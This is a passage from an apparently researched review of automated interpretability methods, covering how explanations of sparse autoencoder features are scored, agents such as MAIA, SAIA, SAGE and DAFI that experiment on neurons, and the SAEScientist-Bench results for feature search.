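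The explanations of these features may therefore be true, but a high average score does not show that the autoencoder has found anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues also calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, which distinguished trained models from random ones better than the average score did. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but not of random ones. Some features of the trained models were active on many different words and still had accurate explanations, but averaging over all the features hides them.

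A related check randomises the autoencoder instead of the model. According to McCann's *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that such random baselines match trained autoencoders on interpretability scores.

### One description for many features

McCann is concerned that a description can be true of a feature without identifying it. He analysed 722 features from Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier study. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% shared a label with at least one other feature. The researchers gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features, at 18 places in the two models. Their notes show that these features differ. Some are active in algebra or scientific writing, for example, and others in several languages.

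Information theory gives a measure of how much the labels leave out. If n(a) of the N features have label a, the information that a label gives about which feature it belongs to is

I = log₂ N − Σ (n(a)/N) log₂ n(a)

where the sum runs over the different labels. Identifying one of 722 features takes 9.5 bits, and the labels supply 6.65. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

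Detection cannot expose this problem because it compares texts that activate a feature with texts chosen at random, so "plural nouns" could score well for all 101 features. McCann proposes a harder test called discrimination scoring. For each feature, it finds other features that are active on similar texts and collects passages that activate one but not the other. A judge given the description must then identify the passages that activate the feature. A description that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. The method would cost roughly 32 times as much as detection, and McCann has not yet run it.

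The 82.1% figure probably would not hold for a random sample of features. Nearly all of the most common labels concern singular and plural nouns and verbs, and McCann notes that many of the Gemma features come from the same conceptual region. The same concept may also appear in several layers of a model, in which case a shared label is informative. McCann expects features to share machine-written labels even more often, since automated explainers work from less evidence than the researchers did, but he did not measure this.

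### Finding the source of a bad explanation

When an explanation fails, the fault may lie with the explainer or with the feature itself. A single score cannot distinguish them. DECODE, a visual tool presented by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, is meant to help experts tell which it is. It shows texts from the whole range of a feature's activations, with explanations from three language models and three scores for each explanation. The expert then gives the feature one of five diagnoses:

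- well explained
- missed syntax, where the explanations omit a pattern in the form of the words, such as a shared prefix
- missed context, where they omit a shared topic or tone
- noisy activation, where the texts have no coherent pattern to explain
- incoherent splitting, where two features divide one concept arbitrarily

The last diagnosis requires comparing features. One feature in the study was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated a second feature. The explanation of the second feature, "references to 'state'", was accurate, and only comparing the two features showed that the autoencoder had divided these words arbitrarily.

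Three experts each spent about two hours on the 16,384 features of one autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. Each gave final diagnoses to 85 to 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on their judgements labelled the rest. An estimated 45% to 51% of features were well explained, and 43% to 46% were noisy. If these estimates are roughly right, better explainers would fix only a small part of the problem, because most of the failures come from the autoencoder. The experts did not examine how features affect the output, so some of the "noisy" ones could still have a clear effect on it.

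Kim and colleagues then compared the experts with a rule that used only automatic measures, on 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand. The rule classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained and correctly identified only 10% of them, while the experts identified 67% to 87% across their sessions. The experts were stricter in general, and recognised only 55% to 75% of the well-explained features, compared with 84% for the rule. The rule's pass mark was also lenient, at an average score of 0.35, when guessing gives 0.5.

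One of the researchers made the reference diagnoses for this comparison after reading Claude Opus 4.8's reasons for its own diagnoses, so they are not an independent ground truth. Measured against them, each expert's session had an F1, averaged over the five diagnoses, of 0.37 to 0.41, little better than the rule's 0.36. The labels that the classifier added lowered the sessions' scores. They scored 0.23 to 0.29, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the labels the experts assigned by hand. Reading machine explanations may also bias an expert. One of the three experts usually read them before the texts and later changed three verdicts to "well explained", which Kim and colleagues attribute to anchoring.

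### Ranking with scores, and harder tests

The scores can still be useful for comparing large groups of neurons or features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, describes a model in which only a few neurons can be active at once. Its neurons averaged 0.866 on a detection test where guessing gives 0.5, while those of an equally wide model without this restriction averaged 0.667. A difference this large probably reflects a real difference in how easy the neurons are to describe. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports a similar result under a harder test that scored explanations only on random excerpts. Scores fell considerably, but autoencoder features still did better than the alternatives, especially in early layers.

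Such rankings show which set of features is easier to describe, but they don't establish whether a particular explanation is true. Newer methods include more direct tests of that. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and grades the kinds of evidence for a feature's description. Selected texts that activate the feature are weak evidence on their own, and correct predictions on new texts are moderate evidence. The strongest evidence comes from texts chosen to be easily mistaken for examples, deliberate counterexamples, and checks that the description does not fit similar features equally well. Some recent methods revise an explanation after finding counterexamples, and some use agents to write the tests. SAEExplainer's developers, among others, report both an input test and an output test.

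Causal tests need controls of their own. If a researcher edits a feature and then replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, any change in the output may come from what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Adding only the change in the feature avoids this:

x′ = x + (f′ − f)d

where x is the original list of activations, d is the feature's direction, and f and f′ are its strengths before and after the edit. Even then, an edit can have the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues in which a direction combined two parts. One part varied with the concept but had no influence on the output, and the other could influence the output but was normally inactive. Patching this direction changed the model's answer through a route that the model does not ordinarily use.

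## Agents that experiment on black-box functions and image models

Unlike a fixed pipeline, an agent can test an explanation on new inputs, but this helps only if it chooses the right inputs and interprets the results correctly. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested both abilities on more than 2,000 small functions. The agent could run a function on any input and see the output, but not the function's code. The researchers had built the functions, so they knew the correct description of each one.

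### Functions with known descriptions

A thousand of the functions take numbers. Most are simple operations, such as a straight line, a sine wave or an absolute value. Some have added noise, and others return random values on one interval. Another thousand change strings of letters, for example by reversing them or by turning "abc" into "abd", and 70% of these chain several operations.

The remaining functions imitate parts of a language model. An entity function measures how closely a word relates to a hidden concept, such as plants and botany. To compute it, the researchers instruct Vicuna-13B, an open language model, to answer 1 if the word is related to the concept and 0 if not, and take

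s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. Words that people had associated with the concept averaged 0.85, and unrelated words 0.08. Sixty of the functions respond to either of two concepts, as a polysemantic neuron might. Relation functions return a fact, such as a country's capital, and some have a planted exception, such as returning "undefined" for every country in Asia.

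In one investigation, an agent driven by GPT-4 tested an entity function for road transport. It began with six everyday words, of which only "car" scored high, at 0.98. In a second batch, "bicycle" scored 0.41 and "airplane" almost nothing. The agent hypothesized that the concept was transport and tried more vehicles. "Bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" close to zero. It then narrowed this hypothesis to ground transport and tested five more words. "Motorcycle" scored 0.95 and "scooter" 0.54, while "helicopter", "submarine" and "spaceship" all scored near zero. The agent concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles.

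The agent reached this nearly correct answer in four rounds. Trains are also ground transport, but "train" had scored low, so the agent already had the evidence it needed for the narrower answer and did not use it.

### Marking the descriptions

For numeric functions, the agent writes code that should reproduce the function. If f is the real function and g the agent's version, the attempt succeeds when

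E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1

where E is the average over inputs from −128 to 128. Code for a string function must give exactly the right output on test inputs.

Schwettmann and colleagues score written descriptions with a multiple-choice test. A version of Vicuna fine-tuned for this task reads the description and picks which of three examples fits it. One example comes from the real function and two come from other functions, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

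The numeric test can pass a description that misplaces a function's only interesting feature. One function stays at 9.7 until x is about 4, then drops to 0.7 by about 8. The GPT-4 agent called it on every whole number from −50 to 50, and the outputs clearly showed the drop, with 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. Yet the agent wrote that the drop lay between −6 and 0. Its code is badly wrong on a short stretch and almost perfect elsewhere, so the test's formula gives an error of about 0.04, which counts as a success.

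The table shows the success rates for three of the four language models tested. The fourth, Llama 2 13B, did about as badly as the larger Llama 2 model. In the rows marked "fixed examples", the model ran no experiments and was given the function's output on ten inputs chosen by people, two of which were related to the function.

| Function and method | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
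| Numeric, agent's code | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| String, agent's code | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| String, agent's description | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Entity, agent | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Entity, fixed examples | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Entity, examples then agent | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Relation, agent | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Relation, fixed examples | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Relation, examples then agent | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

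Guessing inflates some of these scores. If the marker always chooses correctly when the description is useful and guesses otherwise, GPT-4's score of 0.56 on entity functions means that only about a third of the test questions had a useful description. The Llama models often made up a function's output instead of calling the function, and averaged 1.4 rounds of experiments per function, compared with 4.1 for GPT-4.

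On entity functions, GPT-4 did far better with ten fixed examples than with free experimentation. This seems to be because agents start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids or to *The New York Times*. The two related examples solve this problem, and further experiments added nothing to GPT-4's score. Further experiments did help on relation functions, where the score rose from 0.74 to 0.92. Experiments therefore seem most useful once the agent has other evidence of what the function responds to.

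Overall, the GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It generally did worse on functions that combine several operations or concepts than on simple ones, and it could miss exceptions that affected only a small part of the inputs. Missing such exceptions matters for real models, where a bias may affect only a small group of inputs.

### MAIA's tools

Several of the same researchers then built MAIA, an agent for real image models, described in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024). MAIA runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It starts with examples known to activate the neuron, as the results on entity functions suggest it should. It writes short Python programs that combine the available tools, and receives the results as numbers and pictures.

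MAIA's basic tool runs the neuron on any image, returns its activation, and highlights the region responsible. Another tool finds the 15 photographs in the ImageNet validation set that activate the neuron most. MAIA can also generate images from written prompts with Stable Diffusion and edit images with a second model, for example by replacing a dog with a lion. It can also use a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe the highlighted regions. This copy is not given MAIA's hypotheses, so its description should be less biased towards them.

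MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA studied one neuron. The photographs that activated the neuron most showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA listed facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible causes, then generated and edited images to test each one separately. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased the activation, which is evidence that the neuron responds to neckwear. The original photographs could not provide this evidence because they showed chins and ties together. MAIA's instructions require it to continue until it has proved or disproved all its hypotheses, then write a full description and a short label such as "wheels on cars".

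### Synthetic neurons and a human baseline

To check MAIA against known answers, Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons out of object detectors, models that find a named object in a picture. Each neuron's activation is the detector's confidence that the object is there. Some neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes, and others to either of two, such as trains or instruments. The most complicated respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog only when there is also a leash.

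Eight human interpretability researchers served as one baseline for MAIA. They received the same instructions and tools, wrote their own programs, and described a quarter of the neurons, with one person per neuron. They typically needed seven rounds of experiments, but took as many as 39 for difficult neurons. The other baseline was MILAN, an earlier model that labels a neuron from the images that activate it most, without running experiments.

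Crowdworkers then saw each synthetic neuron's true label with two competing descriptions and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the human researchers' 53% of the time. This suggests that MAIA was about as good as the researchers, but the comparison with humans used only about 21 neurons. Crowdworkers also preferred the researchers' descriptions to MILAN's 83% of the time, a wider margin than MAIA's. Because they only chose the better of two descriptions, these results don't measure how many of MAIA's descriptions were correct.

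These neurons are also easier than real ones in one respect, because the researchers included only concepts that the object detector could find reliably. This leaves out neurons that detect, for instance, edges or the radial pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels.

### Results on real image models

MAIA next described 100 neurons in each of three trained models: ResNet-152, which classifies images; CLIP, which matches images with text; and DINO, which learned from images without labels. These neurons have no known correct descriptions, so Rott Shaham and colleagues tested how well each description predicted its neuron's activations on new images.

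In this test, GPT-4 turns each method's label into seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images. The prompts from MAIA, MILAN and the human researchers go into a shared pool of 42. For each label, another copy of GPT-4 picks the seven prompts that fit it best and the seven that fit it worst, and the image generator DALL-E 3 turns these into images. The shared pool exposes incomplete labels. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but the label mentions only trains, GPT-4 may pick a prompt for a dog as one of the worst fits, and the neuron will respond strongly to the resulting image.

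On ResNet-152, the images that should activate the neuron produced an average activation of 2.99 with MILAN's labels, 3.50 with MAIA's and 4.15 with the human researchers'. On CLIP, the averages were 2.79, 3.41 and 3.29, so MAIA scored slightly higher than the researchers. On DINO, MAIA did better than the researchers in the three earliest layers tested and worse in the three latest.

MAIA's lead over simpler methods depends on the method. The researchers also report scores for the difference between activating and unrelated images, on which CLIP-Dissect, an older automatic labelling method, did slightly better than MAIA for ResNet-152 (2.23 against 2.17) and CLIP (1.81 against 1.66), but far worse for DINO. This test therefore shows no clear benefit from MAIA's experiments for two of the three models.

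A second test checked whether the descriptions are useful to people. Crowdworkers read a description and chose which of four sets of photographs activated the neuron strongly. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Target model | MILAN | MAIA | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

The human descriptions did best on all three models. With 25 neurons per model and margins of error of 4 to 6 points, the difference between MAIA and the researchers on CLIP could be chance, but the 14-point difference on DINO is less likely to be. I give this test more weight than the one based on generated images, because it uses real photographs and needs no language model to interpret the labels. On this evidence, MAIA was better than MILAN and somewhat worse than an expert with the same tools.

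### Finding spurious features and biases

A classifier may learn to recognise an object by something that often appears with it. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a small ResNet on pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against one kind of background, such as snow or jungle. The model's accuracy was 73.1% on test pictures in which the pairings had changed.

The researchers picked the 50 most informative neurons in the model's last layer and asked MAIA which of them responded to a single breed regardless of background. MAIA, which could generate images of each breed in different settings, kept 22. A new classifier using only these neurons reached 83.7% accuracy. A classifier using all 50 reached 77.9%, and one using 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method reached 75.7%, so the improvement did not come just from having fewer neurons. The researchers also had GPT-4V describe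 the images that most activated each neuron, without running experiments, and kept the neurons whose descriptions concerned dogs and not backgrounds. Accuracy with those neurons was only 69.0%.

This is the best evidence that MAIA's experiments matter, because the result does not depend on anyone's judgement of a description. However, the researchers had told MAIA what a spurious neuron was and which environments appeared in training, though not which breed went with which background. With a small balanced set of pictures, in which breed and background are unrelated, the statistical method reached 86.5% using 22 neurons. MAIA is therefore most useful when no such set is available.

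MAIA also looked for kinds of images that a classifier handles badly. It found that the classifier was likely to mislabel black labradors, which MIT CSAIL interprets as a bias towards yellow ones. MAIA found no uneven behaviour for other classes, such as flagpoles. The researchers call this work exploratory and did not measure how many biases MAIA missed.

### How MAIA fails

Some failures come from the image tools. The editing model might remove the wrong object or change too much of the picture, and Stable Diffusion had trouble with requests such as "a flagpole without a flag". If MAIA asks for a picture without a flag and gets one with a flag, it can draw the wrong conclusion from a well-designed experiment. The researchers told it to request replacements instead of removals, which only partly solved the problem. Switching to DALL-E 3 raised the average activation on test images from 3.56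 to 4.64 for ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 for CLIP, but not for DINO. DALL-E 3 also generated the test images, which may have favoured labels developed with it.

MAIA shows confirmation bias, which better tools would not fix. In one case it generated an underwater picture that activated the neuron more than any of the photographs had. It then stopped and wrote a label specific to that picture, without checking whether the neuron was responding to something more general. Rott Shaham and colleagues also report that MAIA draws conclusions from too few images, and say it needs human supervision to catch such mistakes.

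The choice of backbone mattered too. LLaVA-Next, an open model, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro both tended to describe the pictures instead of revising their hypotheses, and to copy the example code in the instructions. When given the result for a dog standing on grass, Gemini reported an activation for a cat lying on grass, although no such picture had been generated.

### Adding self-reflection

SAIA, a successor to MAIA, checks its conclusion before accepting it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to find which visual attributes an image model relies on to recognise an object, such as flowers for a vase. The agent, driven by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first investigates much as MAIA does and reaches a conclusion. A separate copy of Claude then writes prompts for two sets of images of the object, one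 with the attribute and one without. If the target model's scores for the two sets differ too little, the agent sees the results and starts another round. In one example, it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. In the check, pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, which suggested a better explanation.

The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models, each deliberately built to rely on a particular attribute. The attributes were of 18 types, including colour, material, background, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each model combines an object detector with an attribute detector. For example, a bird detector that relies on beaches gives its full score to a bird on a beach and a lower score to a bird elsewhere. The researchers can set how much lower. They can therefore check SAIA's answers against an exact known answer,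 although the reliance is only a simple rule attached to a detector.

Li and colleagues measured how often the agent's conclusion correctly predicted whether each of 20 new images would score high or low. This accuracy rose over successive rounds of reflection, and most runs stopped after two to four rounds. SAIA did better than both a MAIA-style agent with the same backbone and tools and the best of ten independent MAIA-style runs, so extra attempts alone do not explain the improvement.

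However, the measure is nearly the same as the check SAIA uses to revise its conclusions, so one would expect reflection to raise it. In a more independent test, GPT-4 judged which of two conclusions was closer to the planted reliance. On models with strong reliance, it chose SAIA's over each alternative about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Reflection seems to help modestly.

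The gain was larger on ten models that relied on two attributes. Five of these models needed both attributes, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both in four of the five, and the MAIA-style agent found both in none. For the other five models, either attribute was enough. SAIA found both in only one of those, and the MAIA-style agent again in none. The researchers think SAIA stops too early when either attribute is enough, since a conclusion that names only one can already predict the scores well.

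SAIA also did worse when the planted reliance contradicted common associations, as with an apron detector that responded more strongly to men. Li and colleagues suggest that Claude's expectations limit which hypotheses it considers. This failure is worrying in a tool meant to find unexpected behavior, although reflection improved the scores on these models too.

When applied to widely used models, SAIA reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that YOLOv8, which detects objects for self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Scores on new images were consistent with both conclusions. Nobody knows the full list of attributes these models rely on, so the share SAIA found is unknown.

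### Current use

By October 2026, researchers were using agents of this kind as one step in a larger procedure. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds classifiers that make each decision from a short list of recognisable concepts. It starts with the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder and keeps only the few dozen needed for a task. A MAIA-style agent then names these, for example by editing images to see whether a feature responds to colour or shape. Naming every feature this way would take too many resources.

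Stammer and colleagues still recommend that a person check the names, which is practical for a few dozen. That person may also notice when the classifier relies on a concept that only happens to accompany the right answer, a problem that remains even if the concept is named correctly.

Neither the SAIA paper nor the AnyBottle paper reports new results on FIND or on MAIA's original neurons with a more recent backbone model. The MAIA-style agent in the SAIA study did use a newer model than GPT-4V, but its results cannot be compared with the 2024 ones because the targets and the score were different. The published scores on the original tests are still for GPT-4 and GPT-4V, and a current model might do much better.

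## Agents that explain and find features in language models

Some of MAIA's experiments failed because an image generator drew the wrong picture. An agent that studies a language model avoids this problem because it can write its own test inputs. Since late 2025, several groups have built such agents for neurons and for the features of sparse autoencoders. Most of these agents receive a feature and explain it, while others receive a concept and search for the feature that represents it. Someone checking a model for dangerous knowledge is more likely to need the second kind, because they know which concept matters but not which of many thousands of features represents it.

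### Testing explanations on new text

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of explaining a feature among several copies of GPT-5. The SAGE agent starts from the ten texts on Neuronpedia that activate the feature most and proposes four explanations. For each explanation, it writes a text that should activate the feature, runs the target model on it and compares the measured activation with the prediction. If they match, SAGE accepts the explanation. If they partly match, it revises the explanation and tests again. If the result contradicts the prediction, it tries a different text, and it rejects the explanation after repeated failures. A last step combines the accepted explanations, so a feature with two meanings can get a two-part description.

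Neuronpedia described one feature of Qwen3 4B as responding to English contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the explanation to the ending of "can't". Another feature, in Gemma 2 2B, responds to code that locks a resource so that two processes cannot use it at once. SAGE confirmed this in Python, C++ and Java, and found that the feature stays inactive on "He turned the lock on the door".

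The evaluation covered 120 features, ten chosen at random from each of four layers in each of three models. The baseline was Neuronpedia's one-shot procedure, which also used GPT-5 as the explainer. The two measures are generative accuracy, defined as for SAEExplainer, and predictive accuracy, a simulation score on texts the explainer had not seen. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Target model | Generative, one-shot | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one-shot | Predictive, SAGE |
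|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The large gains are in generative accuracy, which is almost the same test SAGE runs on its own explanations before accepting them. Predictive accuracy, which is more independent of SAGE's loop, rose only from 0.64 to 0.71 on average. The baseline also had only one attempt at each feature, and Choi and colleagues had raised scores with extra attempts alone. A best-of-several baseline, like the one in the SAIA study, would have shown how much of SAGE's gain came from its experiments.

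InterpAgent, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, tests each hypothesis on a fixed number of texts. It writes 12 that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched controls that should not, then scores the hypothesis on seven measures. Detection and fuzzing are two of them. Three others use a language model's ratings or a measure of text similarity to judge how well the hypothesis fits the feature's activating texts. The last two are statistics on the activations themselves: the p-value of a t-test and the effect size

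d = (ā₊ − ā₋) / s

where ā₊ and ā₋ are the average activations on the predicted positives and the controls, and s is their pooled standard deviation. InterpAgent ranks the competing hypotheses on every measure, averages the ranks, and uses the weakest measures to guide its next revision. A poor detection score, for example, suggests that the hypothesis is too broad.

For one feature, the one-shot explanation was about expressing knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, and its effect size was 0. InterpAgent's revisions added that the texts were in informal French, and the best revision reached 2.53. But another revision, in nearly the same words, had an effect size of −0.72, because its predicted positives activated the feature less than its controls did. With 12 positives and 12 controls, the score seems to depend a good deal on which texts the agent writes.

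In the main result, a revised hypothesis ranked above the one-shot original for 64% of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini as the backbone, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. The paper presents these as consistent improvements, but the original competed against up to four revisions. If all five hypotheses were equally good and the ranking were random, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The Gemini and Claude results are close to that figure, and the GPT-4o mini result is well below it. In the larger Gemini run, the original and the four revisions each won between 17.5% and 24.5% of the time, which is about what chance would produce. The 80% figure would be somewhat lower if the loop often stopped early, but these win rates still give little evidence that revision helped. Comparing the original with only the final revision would have been a clearer test.

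### Neurons with several meanings

A single description fits a polysemantic neuron poorly, however carefully an agent tests it. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the explanation before refining it. One agent writes a deliberately broad explanation of the texts that activate the neuron most. A second breaks this explanation into single conditions, and a third groups the conditions by meaning. A refinement agent then rewrites the explanation for each group separately, based on how well earlier versions predicted the neuron's activations.

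NeuronScope found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These counts are a rough guide at best because they depend on where the boundaries between clusters fall. Refinement raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10 in all 12 combinations of model and layer. In Gemma's layer 18, it rose from 0.517 to 0.619. In a closer study of 20 Llama neurons, the scores levelled off after about five rounds.

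The baseline in this comparison is NeuronScope without its refinement agent, so the gain is evidence that revising explanations with activation feedback helps. It does not show whether splitting them helps. Part of the gain is unsurprising, because the refinement agent revises explanations to raise the same kind of score that measures the result.

### Joining what activates a feature to what it does

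All three systems mainly describe the texts that activate a neuron or feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had shown that such descriptions often fail to predict a feature's effect on the output. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an agent that describes the input pattern and the output effect separately and then tries to state how they are connected. For example, one feature of Gemma 2 2B responds to tourism, and amplifying it makes the model more likely to mention destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. DAFI's combined explanation is that the feature links tourism to particular places.

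DAFI scores the three parts separately and spends up to ten rounds revising whichever part fails. For the input description, a language model writes texts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. If A is the share of the first group that activates it and B is the share of the near misses that leave it inactive, the input score is

2AB / (A + B)

so a description that catches every trigger but only half of the near misses scores 0.67. The output score is the share of the increase in next-token scores that falls on tokens fitting the description, minus a penalty for tokens that fit it but which the feature suppresses. A language model rates the connection between the two from 1 to 5.

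On 100 features, DAFI's input score was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE at about the same cost. Its output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for Gur-Arieh and colleagues' token-change method. Both comparisons somewhat favor DAFI, because it revises its descriptions until they score high enough on these same measures, and the other methods don't. The token-change method also makes only one attempt and uses less than 1% as many tokens as DAFI.

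Claude Code, a general coding agent, is a better comparison because it could see its scores and also had ten rounds. On 25 features it reached 94.0% on input and 54.8% on output, and its average rating for the connection was 4.0, the same as DAFI's. It used 13.3 million tokens per feature, about 18 times as many as DAFI. The main advantage of a specialised agent here seems to be that it uses fewer tokens, and perhaps that it writes better output descriptions.

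DAFI can also store successful revisions as written advice for later features. On features it had not worked on, its pass rate on all three parts rose from 58% to 92% after it collected advice from 120 other features. Most of the rise came within the first 20 of these. The same advice raised the input score on a different model, Qwen3 1.7B, from 75.3% to 80.5%.

Of 250 features, 215 had passing descriptions of both input and output. The two descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29% of these. For another 64%, the concepts differed but Liu and colleagues judged them to be connected. They found no connection for the remaining 7%, such as a feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". The 64% figure is somewhat uncertain because a language model can invent a plausible link between many pairs of ideas. For example, one feature in this group responds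 to "alone" and promotes words like "horrible" and "disgusting", which DAFI explains as isolation evoking negative feelings. Two researchers who rated 40 features agreed with the automatic verdict on at least 92.5% of them, but they were also judging whether the links were plausible.

Better evidence comes from a task that DAFI had not optimised for. A language model used DAFI's descriptions to choose which of 500 features would be good for steering. Averaged over stricter and looser selections, the chosen features steered 23% better than no selection, while an existing filter did slightly worse than no selection.

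### Searching for a feature

InterpAgent's second component looks for features. The user supplies groups of prompts, such as texts in different languages, and the program records every feature's activation on each prompt. A statistical test then picks features that are much more active in one group than in the others, and a language model screens these candidates. For the Romance languages, 18 of 2,453 candidates passed this screening. Because the component runs the same statistics every time, it is closer to a fixed pipeline than to an agent.

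The program also works on ordinary neurons. In a small model of Python code with most of its weights set to zero, it found two of the four neurons that researchers had identified by hand as helping to close quotation marks. The manual analysis took about a day, and the program took under two minutes. But the user had already sorted the prompts into categories that included single-quoted and double-quoted strings, and choosing the right categories is a large part of the work.

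In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), each of the 20 tasks gives the agent a concept and one layer of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The agent itself must pick the feature that best represents the concept from an autoencoder with 131,072 features. The tasks cover 17 concepts, three of which appear at both layers tested. The concepts include six languages, cats, job postings, tax filing and clinical symptoms.

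The agent writes its own test texts and sends up to 64 at a time to a tool. The tool either lists the features that respond most strongly or measures candidate features that the agent names. The agent has no internet access and decides how many tests to run. Ten agents each attempted every task three times.

Three scores measure the submitted feature against an expert reference, a feature that Tan and colleagues had selected in advance. The rank score asks how prominent the feature is when the model reads text about the concept. On each of eight such texts, the evaluation ranks all 131,072 features by their activation, with 1 as the strongest. If r is the submitted feature's average rank and r* is the expert feature's,

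Rank = 100 × 2r* / (r + r*)

A feature as prominent as the expert's scores 100, and a more prominent one can score up to 200.

The activation score measures whether the feature distinguishes the concept from similar things. The eight texts compete with 12 controls, eight of which are deliberately confusing, such as an English sentence about Portuguese grammar. If P is the probability that a randomly chosen concept text activates the feature more than a randomly chosen control, counting ties as half, then

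Activation = 100 × max(0, 2P − 1)

so guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 100.

For the steering score, the evaluation steers the model with the feature while the model answers 20 unrelated requests. GPT-4o rates how strongly the concept appears in each answer, from 0 to 4. If T is the average rating with the feature, T₀ the average without steering and T′ the average with a random direction of the same size,

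Steering = 100 × max(0, T − max(T₀, T′)) / 4

The overall score is the plain average of the three.

| Agent | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
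| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The best agents come close to the expert reference at separating a concept from its neighbours but reach only about half of its steering score. The top three are less than a point apart, and Kimi K3's overall score had a standard deviation of 1.9 between runs, so their order means little. Scores tend to rise with general ability, although only four of the models can be compared directly. Agents were also inconsistent, ending with the same feature in all three runs on only 20% to 55% of tasks, depending on the agent.

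Agents that searched more did not reliably do better. Kimi K3 wrote about 39 texts per task and tested 32 features, while Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 83 texts, tested 67 features and came sixth.

### The Portuguese task

Agents with the same tool reached very different answers on the Portuguese task. GPT-5.6 Sol retrieved the 80 most active features on eight Portuguese passages, then widened the search to the top 500 and compared candidates on new texts. One candidate had an activation of 33.83 on a passage about Sunday mornings but none on a request to book a restaurant table. Sol instead chose a weaker feature that activated on both texts, at 7.04 and 6.62, but not on Spanish.

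Sol's feature separated the evaluation texts perfectly and scored 88.75 on steering, above the 85.00 for the expert's feature. When the evaluator steered Gemma with it, the model answered most requests in fluent Portuguese. But the feature's activations were weak, so its average rank was 642.6, compared with 13 for the expert's feature. Its rank score was therefore about 4 (100 × 26/655.6), and its overall score was 64.2. Kimi K3 submitted the expert's own feature and scored 95.0.

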